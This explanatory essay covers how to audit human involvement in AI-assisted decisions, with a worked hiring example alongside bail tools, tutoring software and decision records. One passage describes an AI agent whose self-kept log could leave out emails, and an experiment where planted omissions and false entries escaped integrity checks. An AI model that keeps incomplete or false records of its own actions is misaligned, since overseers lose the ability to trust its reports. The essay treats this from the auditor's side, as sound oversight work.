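Suppose the standard for the hiring example is that a person reads each application before its outcome is final. The applicant at rank 21 gets an individual score of 0. Over the five rounds, the recruiter reads 100 of the 1,000 applications, so the total is 100 and the ratio is 0.1. If the recruiter only skimmed 40 of those 100 and the auditor gave each of the 40 half marks, the average would be 0.08.

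A ratio doesn't show the scale of a problem. If the company ran ten rounds instead of five, the number of unread applications would rise from 900 to 1,800, but the ratio would still be 0.1. Waters and colleagues therefore suggest using totals to compare the overall impact of two systems.

The company could also argue that a hire matters 200 times as much as a rejection and set the sizes $D_i$ accordingly. The ratio formula would then give $(95 + 5 \times 200)/1000$, or about 1.1, but a share can't exceed 1. Dividing by the total weight of 1,995 instead of by $N$ would correct this and give 55%. The company would still have raised its score from 10% to 55% without reading another application, so the auditor should settle any weights before seeing the results.

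### Bail and parole

Waters and colleagues apply their scores to criminal risk assessment tools such as COMPAS, which use information like age and previous convictions to predict whether someone will reoffend. They compare a human alone, a tool alone, and a human using a tool across three kinds of decision: estimating the risk, releasing someone after arrest, and granting parole. Courts almost never let a tool release anyone by itself, so for the tool alone they imagine that a fixed risk score determines the decision.

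They rate the content of a decision mainly by its public utility, but they treat a decision as unacceptable, however useful, if it violates someone's rights or comes from a system with a fairness score below 0.8. The fairness score compares error rates and accuracy between groups, and a score of 1 means that the groups are equal. They take the 0.8 threshold from the "four-fifths" rule in American discrimination law. A separate procedural score averages transparency, openness to public influence, and legal responsibility for mistakes.

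These are their ratings for bail and parole:

| Who decides | Violates rights? | Fairness | Procedural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | No | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tool alone | Unclear | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Human using a tool | Unclear | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0.2 |

Waters and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the tools led to slightly more releases and slightly better choices about whom to release, although more people on bail missed court dates. They think the overall benefit was small but would have been larger if people had always followed the tools. That fits Angelova and colleagues' finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. But Waters and colleagues add that some overrides seem to have protected people's rights.

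None of these findings affects the scores. The size of the utility rating depends only on the kind of decision (5 for bail, 10 for parole), and the rating is positive if the decision is accurate and negative if not. Fairness is the same in every row because Waters and colleagues found too little evidence to separate humans from tools. The procedural scores differ, but the researchers acknowledge that these are their own estimates. Their central estimate of fairness, 0.75, is below the 0.8 cutoff and would rule out all three arrangements, including judges working alone.

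The case study is little help in deciding whether courts should use these tools, but it shows which measurements are missing. It treats a judge with a tool as a separate system from either one alone, an approach that also makes sense for a recruiter with ranking software. A hiring audit would do better to start with a standard that auditors can check against records, such as whether anyone opened an application.

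### Choosing the question in advance

An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the records can pick one that makes the company look good. To avoid this kind of problem in education research, *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to five things beforehand, much as psychologists preregister their studies. The paper calls this the Agency Allocation Framework. Its example is a student who gets stuck on a problem while using tutoring software.

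1. **The decision.** The researchers study what the student does next. The software might let them ask for a hint, try again or give up. They could also ask a teacher or take a break, but the software has no record of those options.
2. **The decision-makers.** The student acts, but the software controls when hints are available and how many attempts the student gets. A school may also limit the use of hints.
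3. **The choice architecture.** This is the way the software arranges the options. If a hint appears automatically after repeated errors, the software has more control than if the student must ask for one.
4. **The evidence and who is accountable.** Logs contain hint requests, errors and response times, but they don't show whether the student felt free to refuse help.
5. **The time horizon.** Hints may reduce errors on today's problem but leave the student worse at judging when they need help by the end of the course.

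The fourth step is the most useful for a hiring audit. Borchers and colleagues want researchers to say in advance which explanations for a behavior are plausible, how they would test each one, and who would be responsible under each. For example, a student who constantly asks for hints might be exploiting the software to avoid work, using it well, or depending on it because it reveals too much. Similarly, the auditor should decide, before looking at the data, to use the recruiter's first answers to test whether the recruiter copies the software.

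Borchers and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of how people handle a decision, without assuming it reveals their intentions. Their tutoring example contains no student data, and they haven't yet tested whether two researchers would describe the same system in the same way. Their framework also has no rule for reaching a verdict.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) requires an auditor checking a claim about an AI agent to specify several things before examining any records. These are the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. In one example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. A single email without a valid approval contradicts the claim, if the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence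 that no email is missing from the records. If the records aren't enough to decide either way, the verdict is "undecidable".

A log that the agent writes about itself isn't enough, even if a digital signature protects it from later changes, because the agent may never have recorded some of its emails. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in an agent's records. Integrity checks on the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

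### A record made before the decision takes effect

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations record each consequential decision before acting on it. The paper is mainly concerned with companies that build advanced AI, but it recommends such records for banks, hospitals and other users too. The record names the person who made the decision, whoever supplied the evidence, and anyone who challenged the decision beforehand and what they said. It also states whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The organisation later adds what happened.

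An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary stating that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and how it turned out. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

With such a record, the supervisor could check whether a warning came early enough to matter and whether the decision-maker responded to it. Outsiders could also follow published counts of how many decisions people challenged, changed or stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number changed after a challenge the most informative. A large number of stops could mean either that supervisors are vigilant or that the earlier work is poor.

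At the hiring company, the record for the cutoff would be the most important. Suppose that in January, before the first round, an employee warned that a cutoff of 20 would leave nine in ten applications unread, and a director approved it anyway without replying. The log of the hiring rounds contains none of this. *ClinGuard* (2026), a format for clinical AI systems, also has fields for the options considered and the reasons for rejecting them. If the company used similar fields, the auditor could see whether anyone had considered a cutoff of 50.

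When a record is written matters because, as Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency*, a reader can't distinguish an accurate explanation written later from a rationalisation. But a timely record can still be empty or false. Brandes tested an automatic check on the format of decision records and found that it accepted one with blank entries for the claim, the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision. No check on the record alone can catch a lie written in the correct format. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

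Rosenbacke and colleagues have not tested their proposal either, and three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review. A supervisor would need to compare the records with evidence that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as server logs.

### An audit of the five hiring rounds

Suppose the company's website says that a person considers every application. The applicant at rank 21 disputes this, and an auditor investigates.

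The complaint concerns individual applicants, so the auditor uses one applicant's outcome as the unit of analysis, which gives 1,000 units. The period runs from January, when someone set the cutoff, to the end of the fifth round. An application passes if someone with the power to change its outcome opened it before the outcome was final. Nobody can consider an application without opening it, so the test can refute the company's claim. It can't prove the claim, because someone can open an application without considering it.

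A separate firm hosts the applications and logs each time someone opens one. The company's email server records when each rejection went out. If the hosting firm had lost a day of its log, the auditor would have to mark any affected applications as undecidable instead of assuming that nobody had read them.

Next, the auditor lists the choice points and the options at each one.

| Choice point | Chooser | Options | Choice events |
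|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the cutoff | A director | Any number from 1 to 200 | 1 |
| Ranking the applicants | Software | Any order | 5 |
| Recommending an answer | Software | Interview or reject | 100 |
| Answering | Recruiter | Interview or reject, until 17:00 | 100 |
| Hiring | Manager | Any of the ten people interviewed | 5 |

Given their options, neither the recruiter nor the manager could have helped the applicant at rank 21, but the director could have by choosing a higher cutoff.

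To measure the software's influence on the 100 applications on the recruiter's screen, the auditor compares the recruiter's first answers with the final ones. The recruiter changed 30 of them after seeing the recommendations. This measure doesn't apply to the other 900 applications, which never received a human answer, so the auditor should report the two groups separately.

The auditor might also rerun the ranking to find out why an applicant came 21st, for example by removing a gap in their employment history. An unchanged rank wouldn't prove that the gap had no effect. Mahale describes a simple chain of steps in which one step affects the result both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the two effects cancel out exactly, so the measured total effect is zero even though the step was influential. An employment gap could likewise lower one part of an applicant's score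 and raise another.

The ratio score is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i = \frac{100}{1000} = 0.1$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if application $i$ passes and 0 if it doesn't.

The auditor can now say that someone able to change the outcome opened 10% of the applications in time, and that the application ranked 21st was not one of them. The company's claim is false, and it would be false even if only one application had gone unopened. The auditor can add that the recruiter changed 30 of 100 answers after seeing the software's recommendations, but might have changed some of them anyway.

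The score doesn't show that AI made 90% of the decisions, because the director's cutoff was necessary for those 900 rejections too. It also doesn't show that the rejections were wrong, that the recruiter read the other 100 applications carefully, or that anyone deserves blame.

### Raising the score with extra clicks

Suppose the company responds by adding a screen on which an assistant must press "confirm" for each applicant below the cutoff. At one second each, the 900 confirmations take 15 minutes. Reading the applications at three minutes each would take 45 hours.

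The new confirmation clicks change nobody's outcome, but they greatly raise some scores. The human share of choice events rises from 106 of 211 (50%) to 1,006 of 1,111 (91%). If the standard is that a person approved the outcome, the ratio score rises from 10% to 100%. The auditor's own test is also vulnerable, because every application passes if the assistant has the authority to reverse a rejection and the screen automatically opens each application.

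Something similar already happens in hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks to reject each candidate.

To expose human steps that add only a click, the company should report the number of cases at each human step, the median time spent on each case, and the number of times the person departed from the software's output.

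| Human step | Cases | Median time | Departures from the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's answers | 100 | 3 minutes | 10 |
| The assistant's confirmations | 900 | 1 second | 0 |

The company should also follow Rosenbacke and colleagues' advice to publish any change to its counting rules. If it starts counting confirmations, it should also report the old rule's score, which is still 10%.

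A count of zero departures is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to check the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes too far in concluding that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing its work. If the software makes mistakes in 2% of cases, there is a 13% chance that a batch of 100 contains none, and even a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to correct. In the hiring example, nobody knows the error rate.

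The company could require a reason for every agreement and disagreement, and have someone check a sample of the agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. But the assistant could get a chatbot to write 900 plausible reasons. A test with planted errors, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends, would be harder to fake. The auditor could take 20 applications from people the company later hired, change the names, and add them to the assistant's queue. An assistant who read the applications should notice most of the errors, while one who only clicked would reject all 20.

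The planted applications would also expose a company that told its assistant to reverse a few rejections at random to make the report look better. If the assistant reversed 1% of rejections, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of reversing the rejection of any of the 20 planted applications.

A company that doesn't want to spend 45 hours reading applications could leave these rejections automated, which the ICO allows if employers apply the legal safeguards. To describe the process honestly, the company would then report a score of 10% and remove the sentence about considering every application from its website.
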